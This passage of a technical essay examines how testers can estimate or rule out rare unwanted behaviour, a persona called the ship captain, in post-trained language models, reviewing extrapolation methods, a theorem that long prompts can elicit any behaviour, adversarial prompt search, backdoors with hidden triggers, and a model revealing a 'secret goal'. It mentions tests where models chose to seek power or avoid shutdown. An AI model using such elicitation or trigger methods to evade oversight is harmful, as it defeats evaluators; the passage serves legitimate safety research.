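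According to the post, ARC usually answers that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". If the model has learned that untrue prompts tend to be unkind, the method should find this in the weights. The critic finds this standard reasonable but doubts that it would help with ordinary misbehaviour, because a model probably doesn't "know" how often users will trigger it. The critic also spent a year at ARC and could not work out what "knows" means here. If it means a probability that a scheming model uses in its plans, the task is to read one belief out of the model, and fitting distributions to activations doesn't obviously help with that.

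Another objection is about triggers that no reasonable distribution would include. In an example credited to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody can yet factor. Any distribution a tester writes down will give those factors an astronomically low probability, so a correct estimate would be astronomically low too. ARC acknowledges the problem. Hilton's talk, which is not a reply to the post, contains a partial answer. He suggests that a tester could define a distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs whose hash begins with many zeros, without being able to produce such an input. "Prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048" would be a definition of the same kind, but the tester would first have to think of the trigger.

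The critic's main worry is that the estimates may be impossible to make. The post's example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least 100 words that end in "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities. The result on wide random networks is the best evidence against this worry, since it shows that calculation can estimate the probability of rare events better than sampling in some networks. But it doesn't cover the ChatGPT example, which involves a trained model and a long answer. When asked about complex, interactive behaviour, Hilton agreed that the method would have to handle sampled answers and even outside programs, and called this "scarily ambitious".

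The post describes a modest use of these methods as more promising. A developer could train the model to lower the estimate, even if it isn't a reliable probability. This is little help with the captain, because lowering an unreliable estimate doesn't show how rare he has become.

### What the captain would need

For a single token, the last layer's weights define exactly which activations make that token the most likely. They define no such set of activations for the captain, because whether an answer is his depends on many sampled tokens, and the model computes new activations for each one. GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS cannot represent this, and their published tests cover only single tokens with greedy decoding. Parulekar and Liu list realistic prompts and longer answers as future work.

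A crude substitute would be to add up the estimates for the captain's likely first words, such as "Aye", "Ahoy" and "Arr". That would miss replies in which the captain begins with "I", and it would include replies in which the assistant jokingly says "Aye".

A better version would train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the captain's elicitation probability from the activations at the end of the prompt. The tester would fit a distribution to activations from ordinary prompts, then average the probe's predictions over that distribution. The tester could start with a direction in the activations that tracks the captain, like those Angell and colleagues used for steering.

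Such an estimate would be reliable only if the fitted distribution were accurate for activations that ordinary prompts almost never produce, and if the probe correctly predicted what the model does with those activations. The tester could train the probe on captains that the model plays on request, but a captain who appears unasked may come from different activations. The tester could check the procedure on characters common enough to count directly, but this would leave its estimates for the rarest characters untested.

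### Why a fitted distribution can't show absence

A bell curve or a Student-t distribution gives some probability to every region with any volume. If the mean gap were still −12 but the standard deviation only 0.5, GLD would estimate the chance of "Aye" at about 1 in 10¹²⁷. The estimate would be the same whether or not any prompt could produce "Aye".

For some prompt distributions, we can tell that such an answer must be wrong. In the earlier example of 20 tokens drawn uniformly, each prompt has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so the true probability of "Aye" is either zero or at least that large. A fitted curve can return a value between zero and 1 in 10⁹⁴ because it covers activations between those of real prompts. GA-AMLS has the same problem, since the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu state that GA-AMLS is not a certification method.

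The exception is a token whose winning region has no volume, such as an unargmaxable token, which greedy decoding can never pick. The tester can prove that the region has no volume from the last layer's weights, without fitting a distribution.

QLD returns exactly zero when "Aye" wins in none of the recombined samples. With 65,536 samples, its smallest possible estimate above zero is 1 in 4.3 billion, but a zero does not show that the rate is below about one in a billion, because the 4.3 billion combinations all reuse the same 65,536 pieces. Suppose "Aye" wins exactly when b has a feature that appears in one prompt in 100,000, whatever a is. There is a 52% chance that none of the samples has the feature, and QLD then returns zero for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. Unless the tester knows how a and b each contribute to "Aye" winning, a zero supports no tighter upper bound on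 the rate than direct sampling would, which for 65,536 prompts is about 1 in 22,000.

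## Extrapolating from the most responsive prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the elicitation probabilities of real prompts instead of from activations. Some prompts are more likely than others to elicit the captain, and the highest probability in a set of prompts tends to rise as the set grows. If the rise follows a regular pattern, a tester who has measured a thousand prompts can forecast the highest probability among a hundred thousand.

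### Fitting the line

Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It has four steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from some distribution and estimate each one's elicitation probability p.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of one in a million scores −2.63, 1% scores −1.53 and 50% scores 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share S of all prompts would score at least as high. Out of 1,000 prompts, the highest gets a share of about 1/1,000, the second 2/1,000, and the tenth 10/1,000.
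4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points and extend it to smaller shares.

To forecast Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n:

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The paper's own last line has log n − b, which doesn't follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the correct sign. Turning the score back into a probability gives

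−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

The slope a is negative, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

The method takes its name from the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this straight-line form. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of distribution, including the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel here because of an analogy with pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power grows. Searching more prompts for the best one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is loose, so the case for the method depends on its tests. A Gumbel limit also doesn't guarantee a straight line. If the scores follow a bell curve, their maximum still approaches a Gumbel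 distribution, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that log S then bends.

### A forecast for the captain

Suppose the best prompt in 10 brings out the captain in one answer in a million, and the best in 100 in one answer in 10,000. In base-ten logarithms, −log p has gone from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Captain's rate at the best prompt |
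|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 1 million | 0.79 | 16% |
| 1 billion | 0.23 | 58% |

The line has a = −5.68 and b = −17.2. We can also use these values to check the sign of b. If the formula used log n − b, it would give the captain a rate of 97% on the best of ten prompts, but the measured rate is one in a million.

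Small measurement errors can change the forecast a great deal. If the best prompt in 10 had given one in 100,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.9%, but if it had given one in 10 million, the forecast would be 18%. The lower measurement produces the higher forecast because it makes the rise to one in 10,000 steeper.

### The worst prompt and the whole deployment

Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among n prompts the worst-query risk. This is the captain's reach over a random set of n prompts, and the method forecasts it as p(n). The forecast is a typical value, not an upper limit, because a set of n prompts has about a 63% chance of containing at least one whose elicitation probability exceeds p(n).

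Their aggregate risk is the chance that the captain appears at least once when the model gives one answer to each of n prompts:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be very different from the forecast for the single most responsive prompt. If the line in the example holds for all prompts, the captain's average rate is about 13 in a million. Over 100,000 prompts, the chance that he appears at least once is then about 74%, although the forecast for the most responsive prompt is only 6.5%. Most of the aggregate risk comes from prompts that each have a modest chance of producing him.

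The same line can forecast how many prompts reliably produce the character. In the example, about one prompt in 240 million would produce him more than 50% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts meant to elicit the instructions. Jones and colleagues then computed the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both would each answer with one fixed harmful sentence. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

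For comparison, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten:

| Prompts measured | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| All sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |

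An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 2,500. A tester with a single forecast for the captain couldn't tell whether it was one of these large misses. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% for forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000.

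The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal method's in 72%. Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the Gumbel-tail line would tend to be too high even when the true tail is straight. The highest scores in a sample are, on average, further out in the tail than the positions the method assigns them, which makes the forecast rise too quickly. The method also fits log S to the scores and then solves for the score, instead of fitting the scores to log S, and this makes the forecast rise faster still. With 44 measured prompts and a forecast for 891, the average forecast on a straight tail is as high as the best of about 2,400 prompts would be.

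Forecasts of aggregate risk made from 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. The deployments in that test had up to 500,000 prompts, but Jones and colleagues drew them with repetition from the same 100,000.

A fixed sentence is a poor substitute for a character, but a smaller test was closer to the captain's case. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 whole answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a telltale keyword appeared anywhere. For the worst prompt among up to 10,000, the forecast was off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest rate among the measured prompts as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. Both errors are small partly because the rates were already high, and a probability of 10% can rise at most tenfold.

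Another test used prompts that didn't ask for bad behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received one of 100,000 sets of instructions for ordinary jobs, such as legal or medical assistant, then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When the researchers averaged the answers over several questions, the two methods did about equally well. The probability of a character is likely to behave more like such an average than like the answer to a single question, because it depends on many word choices, but nobody has tested this.

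The method may be most useful for deciding where to search. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap model that could write many prompts and an expensive one that could write fewer. They chose the model that would find the more effective prompt in 63% of cases, and in 79% of cases where the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100. Someone looking for the captain could use the method to make the same choice before paying for a large search.

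### Using the measured rates without a line

Angell and colleagues forecast from their own importance-sampling estimates. They cite extreme value theory but don't fit a Gumbel or any other curve. If F(τ) is the share of measured prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 2 in 1,000 measured prompts have a rate above 1%, there is a 63% chance that 500 new prompts will include at least one.

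Angell and colleagues tested this on their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, using 30% to forecast the rest, and the forecasts matched well. However, the split was random and each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of a given request's rewordings was measured is about 1 in 7,500. Almost every prompt in the forecast set was a rewording of a request they had already measured, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on new requests.

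The formula also can't extrapolate beyond the highest measured rate. If no measured prompt has a rate above 1%, F(0.01) is 1, and the formula gives zero probability that even a billion new prompts will include one with a rate above 1%.

Better estimates for individual prompts would help either forecast. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their activation-splitting method, GA-AMLS, could supply them. But GA-AMLS estimates how often a token ranks first across many prompts, and the forecasts need to know how often the captain appears across many answers to one prompt, so a tester would have to adapt the method first.

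### Why the line can't show absence

The Gumbel-tail forecast is never zero. The share of prompts above a score can only fall as the score rises, so the slope a is negative. As the number of prompts grows, −log p therefore shrinks towards zero and p rises towards 1. In the captain's case, the forecast reaches 95% at about 10¹⁵ prompts. The prediction that such a prompt exists comes from the choice of a straight line, not from the two measurements.

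Extrapolation would lead to the same conclusion for a model that never learned the captain. An untrained model with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives any particular ten-token speech a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷, with slight differences between prompts. If those differences make −log p for the best prompt shrink by 1% with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the extrapolated line gives the speech a better-than-even chance at the best of about 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts. Only about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens exist, far fewer than the extrapolation requires.

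Suppose instead that no prompt can raise the captain's rate above one in 1,000. The line would continue past that ceiling. One of the other two families in extreme value theory describes maxima with a ceiling, and a tester with enough data could fit it. But any ceiling the tester found would be a finite score, and every finite score corresponds to a probability above zero. An exact zero has a score of minus infinity, which can't be plotted. A tester using this method therefore assumes that the character is present at every prompt used, and estimates only how common he becomes.

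The forecast can still help assess a weaker claim. Suppose a developer claims that the captain's rate will stay below one in 1,000 at the best of 100,000 prompts from a particular distribution. A forecast of 6.5% is a reason to doubt the claim and look for a prompt that exceeds the limit. A forecast of one in a billion would support the claim to the extent that the line can be trusted when extrapolated that far.

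### Where the line fails

In Anthropic's summary of the work, Jones and colleagues compare the method to measuring a lake's temperature near the surface and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method can go wrong, because in summer many lakes have a layer a few metres down where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow measurements don't reveal it.

With 100 prompts, the top ten are a tenth of the sample, which may not be far enough into the tail for the straight line to hold. Other curves can fit the same points. If the captain's scores follow a bell curve through the two measured values in the example, his rate at the most responsive of 100,000 prompts is 1.3% instead of 6.5%, and at the most responsive of a billion it is 11% instead of 58%. If the tail is heavier than the line implies, the forecast will be too low. The falling errors in the table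 suggest that more prompts help, but the ten highest scores always span only about a factor of ten in rarity. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends six factors of ten beyond that span, and the tests covered at most three.

A small, separate group of prompts can cause a larger error. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 quotes a certain sea novel, and the captain appears in half the answers to those prompts. There is a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains none of them. The line may then fit the other prompts very accurately, but it gives 6.5% for the most responsive of 100,000 prompts. The true figure is 50%, because 100,000 prompts will almost certainly include about ten that quote the novel. Fitting the line differently wouldn't fix this, because the thousand scores contain no information about those prompts.

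Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real conversations, using WildChat prompts that carried a toxicity label. They computed the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a small Qwen model, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others. In the tests by Jones and colleagues, forecasts were usually too high. One likely reason for the difference is that their prompts for each substance all came from the same written instruction, so they probably included fewer unusual groups than real conversations do. A heavy tail could also produce forecasts that are too low, and the results don't separate the two causes.

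The forecast also applies only to prompts from the distribution that the tester sampled, so it doesn't cover kinds of prompts that nobody has tried. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not their source, and they acknowledge that users who want to misuse a model will adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum changed the source in a game where a model must keep a password secret. When they forecast the success of stronger attacks from measurements of only the mildest kind, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two distributions of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

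Their remedy is to train the model until the line predicts its worst cases accurately. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't trained on. It also lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. That chance was still above zero, and the researchers could compute it exactly because the password was a single token. In the captain's case, such training would produce a new model that is easier to forecast, but it wouldn't reveal what the original post-training had done to him.

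### Scores at the floor of measurement

This method requires the tester to measure p at each prompt. For a whole character, that usually means sampling answers, and with 500 answers per prompt the lowest nonzero estimate is one in 500. If no captain appears in a prompt's answers, its estimated p is zero and it has no score. Jones and colleagues had this problem in their test with sampled answers, so they raised the number of answers from 100 to 500 for substances where fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour. If too few prompts produce it even then, the tester can't fit a line.

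Near this floor, the ten highest scores may be mostly luck. Suppose the captain's rate is exactly one in 10,000 at every prompt, and a tester samples 500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. About 49 prompts will produce the captain at least once, and about one of those will produce the captain twice. The top ten will typically be one prompt at 2 in 500 and nine at 1 in 500. Extending the line through these ten scores predicts a rate of 1.8% at the best of 100,000 prompts, about 185 times the true rate.

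Sampling new answers to the ten leading prompts would reveal the error, because most of those prompts would not produce the captain again. Importance sampling could measure rates below the floor if the tester had a good proposal model.

If the judge misclassified one in 10,000 ordinary answers as the captain's, a model without the captain would yield the same 49 prompts and the same forecast of 1.8%.

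## Whether an untried prompt could still bring the character out

Forecasts from measured prompts cannot establish that every possible prompt would fail to bring out the ship's captain. A mathematical argument also counts against that claim. Under certain conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

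P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ produces the unwanted behaviour and P₊ everything else, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence has a score from −1 to +1, where in the captain's case −1 would mean unmistakably his. The theorem has three conditions:

- α is above zero.
- P₋ stays distinguishable from P₊. However much text P₋ has already written, the logarithm of its next sentence's probability is higher under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β on average.
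- After every prompt, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.

Then for any ε above zero, some prompt with a length of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is writing. By Bayes' rule, a prompt s changes the odds on P₋ to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If a prompt s consists of k sentences generated by P₋, the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than βk, so it must exceed βk for at least one such prompt. For prompts chosen this way, the ratio grows exponentially with k and eventually outweighs any fixed α, after which the model answers almost exactly as P₋ would.

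For example, suppose the captain's weight is one in a million and each line in his voice is ten times as probable from him as from anyone else:

| Captain's lines in the prompt | Chance that the captain speaks next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 99% |

Here β is log 10, or about 2.3, and for ε = 0.02 the formula gives nine lines. Making the captain a thousand times rarer would add only three more lines, but if his weight were exactly zero, no number of lines would raise it.

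Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt needs log(n)/β more sentences, which is three more of the captain's lines for n = 1,000. If the developer puts protective instructions before the user's text, the extra length needed is roughly proportional to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the assistant's replies are evidence for the assistant character, so the user needs more text than in a single prompt.

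They also tested the construction on Llama 2 13B Chat. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences to prompt the original. About three sentences were enough to make the original disagreeable, roughly as the fitted curve predicted, though some of its answers still included attempts to avoid the behaviour. Their rough estimates of α for this and a second behaviour ranged from one in 66 million to one in 11 trillion, so on this account a few sentences can bring out behaviour that no ordinary sample would contain.

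The estimated β, which measures how easily unwanted behaviour can be told apart from the rest, was about five times as large for the chat model as for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. If so, a character's rarity could be a poor guide to how much prompting it needs. Suppose that before post-training the captain has a weight of 2%, and each of his lines is ten times as probable from him as from anyone else. Post-training then cuts his weight to one in a million but raises that ratio to 100,000. Two of his lines in the prompt would make him the more likely speaker both before and after.

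### What the theorem assumes

A softmax model gives every text up to a fixed length some probability, so we can always split off a captain component with a tiny positive weight, even from an untrained model. But the weight may be too small for the theorem to be useful. Suppose an untrained model gives every token a probability of 1/50,000, and a captain component would typically give the tokens of his speeches a probability of 1/2. For texts of 1,000 tokens, his weight could be at most about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁰⁰. Each captain token in the prompt raises his odds 25,000-fold, so the prompt would need about 1,000 tokens to make him likely, which leaves no room for an answer.

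The assumption that one weight holds for texts of any length is much stronger. If the captain's weight is one in a million, the model must give every speech at least a millionth of the probability that the captain component gives it. If the model gave each token 1% less probability than the captain component does, it would fall below this limit within 1,400 tokens. Post-training could easily cause a shortfall of that size for the base model's captain, so the captain that survives with a fixed weight may be slightly different from the original.

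Distinguishability is the condition most likely to fail in a chat product, because post-training teaches a model that the user's text and the assistant's text have different authors. If a retired sailor writes six salty lines and asks for help with his taxes, the model can infer a lot about the sailor but little about which character will answer. In the theorem's terms, P₊ also contains conversations between captains and assistants, so the captain's lines in the user's turn may hardly favour P₋. The same lines should work much better in the assistant's turn or outside the chat format.

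The condition that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt is also unrealistic, since a captain might stop behaving badly when asked. This matters less, because the proof uses the condition only for the prompt it constructs, which is in the captain's own voice.

Post-training may also do more than change how much weight a model gives each behaviour. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's predictions improve as a prompt includes more examples of some behaviour. They fitted a curve with separate parameters for the behaviour's starting weight, how well the model predicts examples of it, and how much each example shifts the odds. If post-training changes only the starting weight, only the first parameter should change.

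In small models trained on text from five artificial sources, a little further training on one source mainly lowered the weights of the other four. With enough training, the models also became worse at predicting text from those four sources, which no change in the weights can explain. Arora and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour but had not made it harder to bring out with examples.

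The toy result suggests that long enough training could damage the captain himself, but the Llama result suggests that at least one real post-training run stopped well short of that. Neither result shows that the models update by Bayes' rule. On the post-trained toy models, three curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted slightly better.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Other researchers have looked for prompts directly, without assuming a mixture. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from the Wikitext dataset and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of each passage so that a chosen token became the most probable next one. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b:

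| Target token | Share of cases in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in Wikitext | At least 97% |
| One of the model's own 75 likeliest tokens | At least 85% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

When the search reached its target, the number of extra tokens it needed hardly depended on how improbable the target had been. Four or fewer extra tokens were enough to make some of the least probable tokens in the vocabulary the most probable. So a rank near the bottom for "Aye" after "Who am I talking to?" is only weak evidence that no short preamble would put it at the top.

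A better search or a longer prompt might have succeeded in the 54% of cases that failed in the last row, so those failures don't show that the tokens were unreachable. Bhargava and colleagues prove that some outputs are unreachable for a single attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. If the fixed text moves the layer's output too far from the target, k extra tokens can't move it back. But this limit weakens as k grows, and the proof doesn't cover a whole model. The experiments tested only single tokens with greedy decoding, while a captain has to be sustained over many tokens.

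A later result seems to settle the question for whole answers. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for GPT-style models with almost any weights, every output has some input that produces it. The reason lies in how each layer of such a model works. A layer first normalises its input x, which limits its size, then applies a function f to the result and adds x back:

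g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Because LN(x) is bounded, f(LN(x)) is bounded too, say by M. To produce a target output y, we need an x equal to y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side has length at most |y| + M, so it maps a ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind has at least one fixed point, which is the x we need.

However, x can be any list of numbers, while a prompt has to be made of tokens, each of which has one fixed list. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that the set of all token sequences is only countably infinite, so prompts can't cover a continuous space of inputs. The input that would produce the captain may therefore not correspond to any text. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that their proof gives no practical way to find the input. The proof holds for almost any weights, including random ones, so the existence of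 such an input is no evidence that a model ever had the captain.

### Characters that the prompt supplies

A prompt made of the captain's own lines has a similar weakness as evidence. A capable model might continue them convincingly even if its training had never included anyone like him, because the lines show how he talks. If a captain appears, the model may have kept the character or assembled him from the prompt. But if the model is given a page of his lines to continue and still responds as the ordinary assistant, that counts against the character's survival.

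Prompts differ greatly in how much of the character they hand over:

| Prompt | What the prompt supplies | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| "Who am I talking to?" | Nothing about a captain | The captain, his manner and his claim to be human |
| "Who commands this ship?" | The setting | His manner and his claim to be human |
| "Answer as a gruff sea captain who insists he is human" | Every feature the judge looks for | Wording and further details |
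| "Repeat after me: I command this ship and I am human" | The answer | Nothing beyond copying |

If a model can follow any description, it can produce any character, so a claim that no prompt can produce the captain is false. A more useful measure is the least information a prompt must supply for the captain to appear in, say, half the answers. Raising the captain's probability from one in a million to one half takes about 20 bits of evidence, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A well-chosen word can provide ten bits if it singles out one possibility in a thousand, so two words such as "sea captain" could be enough.

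Details the model adds are better evidence that it already had the character than details supplied by the prompt. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and started its private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model gave the goal as making paperclips, a familiar goal for dangerous AIs in writing about AI takeover. The prompt implied a secret goal but didn't specify one. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged the paperclip goal, and attribute it to AI characters in the pretraining data.

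The same approach could work for the captain if he had a distinctive trait. Suppose the base model's captain nearly always commands a ship called the Marigold, while a comparable model inventing a captain from a description uses that name once in 10,000 times. If the post-trained model, given the same description, names the Marigold in three answers out of ten, it has almost certainly kept something of the original captain. A beard and a bad temper would be weak evidence, since any model trained on sea stories could add them.

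Even an unprompted detail can come from a description in the training data. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. A model could therefore produce a character whose speech it had never seen. Whether the model draws on the captain's speeches from its training data or builds him from facts about him makes little practical difference to someone worried about his return, but it matters a good deal for a claim about what post-training removed.

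### What queries alone can't rule out

A tester could instead just try prompts, but a phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10²³ possible forms, and trying a billion a second would take about ten million years. Suppose one model has no captain, and another behaves identically except when one particular phrase in the prompt brings the captain out. Unless the tester happens to try that phrase, both models give the same answers, so no analysis of the answers can tell them apart.

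Reading the weights may not help either, because finding an input that gives a particular output can be infeasible even when the whole calculation is public, as with the hash in ARC's example. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide undetectable behaviour in a classifier.

In ordinary post-training, however, nobody is trying to hide the captain from testers. He is probably most common where they would look first, such as in responses to prompts about ships or requests for the speaker's name. If he doesn't appear there, he is less likely to appear elsewhere.

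Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives this reply some formal support. He considers an attacker who adds examples to the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a prompt meets a secret condition. If training on labelled examples installs the condition, then it is also a way to learn the condition. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the condition, so this kind of attack can't install one that is cryptographically hard to learn.

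Kaneko tested this on four post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the condition depended on one secret position in the prompt, the attacker's success at installing it and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. When the condition depended on a randomly drawn key, which made it hard to learn, both stayed at chance. Ordinary post-training also works mostly through data, so it is unlikely to make the captain's appearance depend on a condition as hard to learn as a hash.

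The result doesn't help a tester find the first example, though, and a model can easily learn to link a character to a single rare phrase. Ordinary data could even create such a link by accident. If members of a fan forum began every post in the captain's voice with the same nonsense greeting, a model might learn to write as him after that greeting and almost nowhere else.

### What clean samples are worth

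We can calculate how much a clean test should change a tester's mind. Suppose the tester gives even odds that the captain is effectively absent, with a rate so far below 10⁻¹² that no feasible sample would contain him, or that he survives at a rate between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻². If he survives, the tester considers each factor of ten in that range equally likely.

Averaging (1 − s)ᴺ, the chance of no captain in N answers at rate s, over this range gives the chance of a clean sample if he survives:

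L = (1/10) × ∫ from −12 to −2 of (1 − 10ᵘ)ᴺ du

A clean sample is practically certain if he is absent. With even odds at the start, the probability of absence after a clean sample is therefore 1/(1 + L):

| Clean answers | Chance of a clean sample if he survives (L) | Probability that he is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 56% |
| 1 million | 57% | 63% |
| 100 million | 37% | 73% |
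| 10 billion | 18% | 85% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 99% |

Ten thousand answers in which the character doesn't appear rule out fewer than half of the ten factors of ten in the range of his possible rates. Each hundredfold increase in the sample rules out about two more and lowers the upper limit on his rate about a hundredfold, but the probability that he is absent rises slowly.

The probability of absence depends as much on the tester's starting assumptions as on the data. If the tester thought that a surviving captain could be as rare as 10⁻²⁰, 100 million clean answers would raise the probability of absence only to about 60%. With the original range, the same answers would raise a starting probability of 10% to 23%, and one of 90% to 96%. Testers should therefore report their starting assumptions along with the result. In all these cases, a single appearance of the captain, confirmed by a person,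 would reduce the probability of absence almost to zero.

The calculation also covers only the set of prompts that the tester sampled from. Suppose the tester adds a third hypothesis, that the captain appears only after one unknown five-token phrase, and gives it a probability of 1%, with the rest split equally between absence and ordinary survival. A hundred million random prompts would almost certainly not contain the phrase, so a clean test is about as likely under this hypothesis as under absence. Because a clean test is less likely under ordinary survival, the probability of a hidden phrase rises from 1% to 1.4%, and absence becomes more likely in the same proportion.

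That is small enough to ignore for most purposes if the developer trained the model in the ordinary way. If the tester had reason to suspect sabotage and started with a 50% probability that a hidden phrase could bring the character out, the same clean test would raise that probability to 59%, and the probability that the character is absent would be only about 30%.

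## Evidence from inside the model and from retraining it

A tester who has the model's weights can look for traces of the ship's captain in its activations, or train the model a little further and see how quickly he comes back. Both tests can reveal a character that sampling would miss, but they can also mislead, because a capable model can represent or learn almost any character, including one that was absent from its earlier training.

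### Directions for characters

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. To find a character's direction, researchers average the activations over text in which the character speaks and compare that with the average over other text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. They cite earlier research showing that such directions can control a model's traits and that post-training can shift its character along them.

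Lu and colleagues wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as gamer and ghost, and combined them with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers per role. A judge sorted the answers into those fully in role, those partly in role (the speaker still called itself an AI) and the rest. For each role with at least ten suitable answers, the researchers averaged the activations at a middle layer over the whole text of those answers. They also ran the procedure on 240 traits, such as "calm" and "flippant".

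In all three models studied, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant near the consultants' end. The "Assistant Axis" of the title is the assistant's average activation minus the average for all the fully played roles.

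These directions seem to survive post-training. When Lu and colleagues gave the post-trained Gemma 2 27B's answers to its base model and repeated the analysis, they found nearly identical main directions. They also took the axis from two post-trained models and steered the base models towards the assistant's end of it. The base models then described therapists and consultants more often when given the opening "My job is to".

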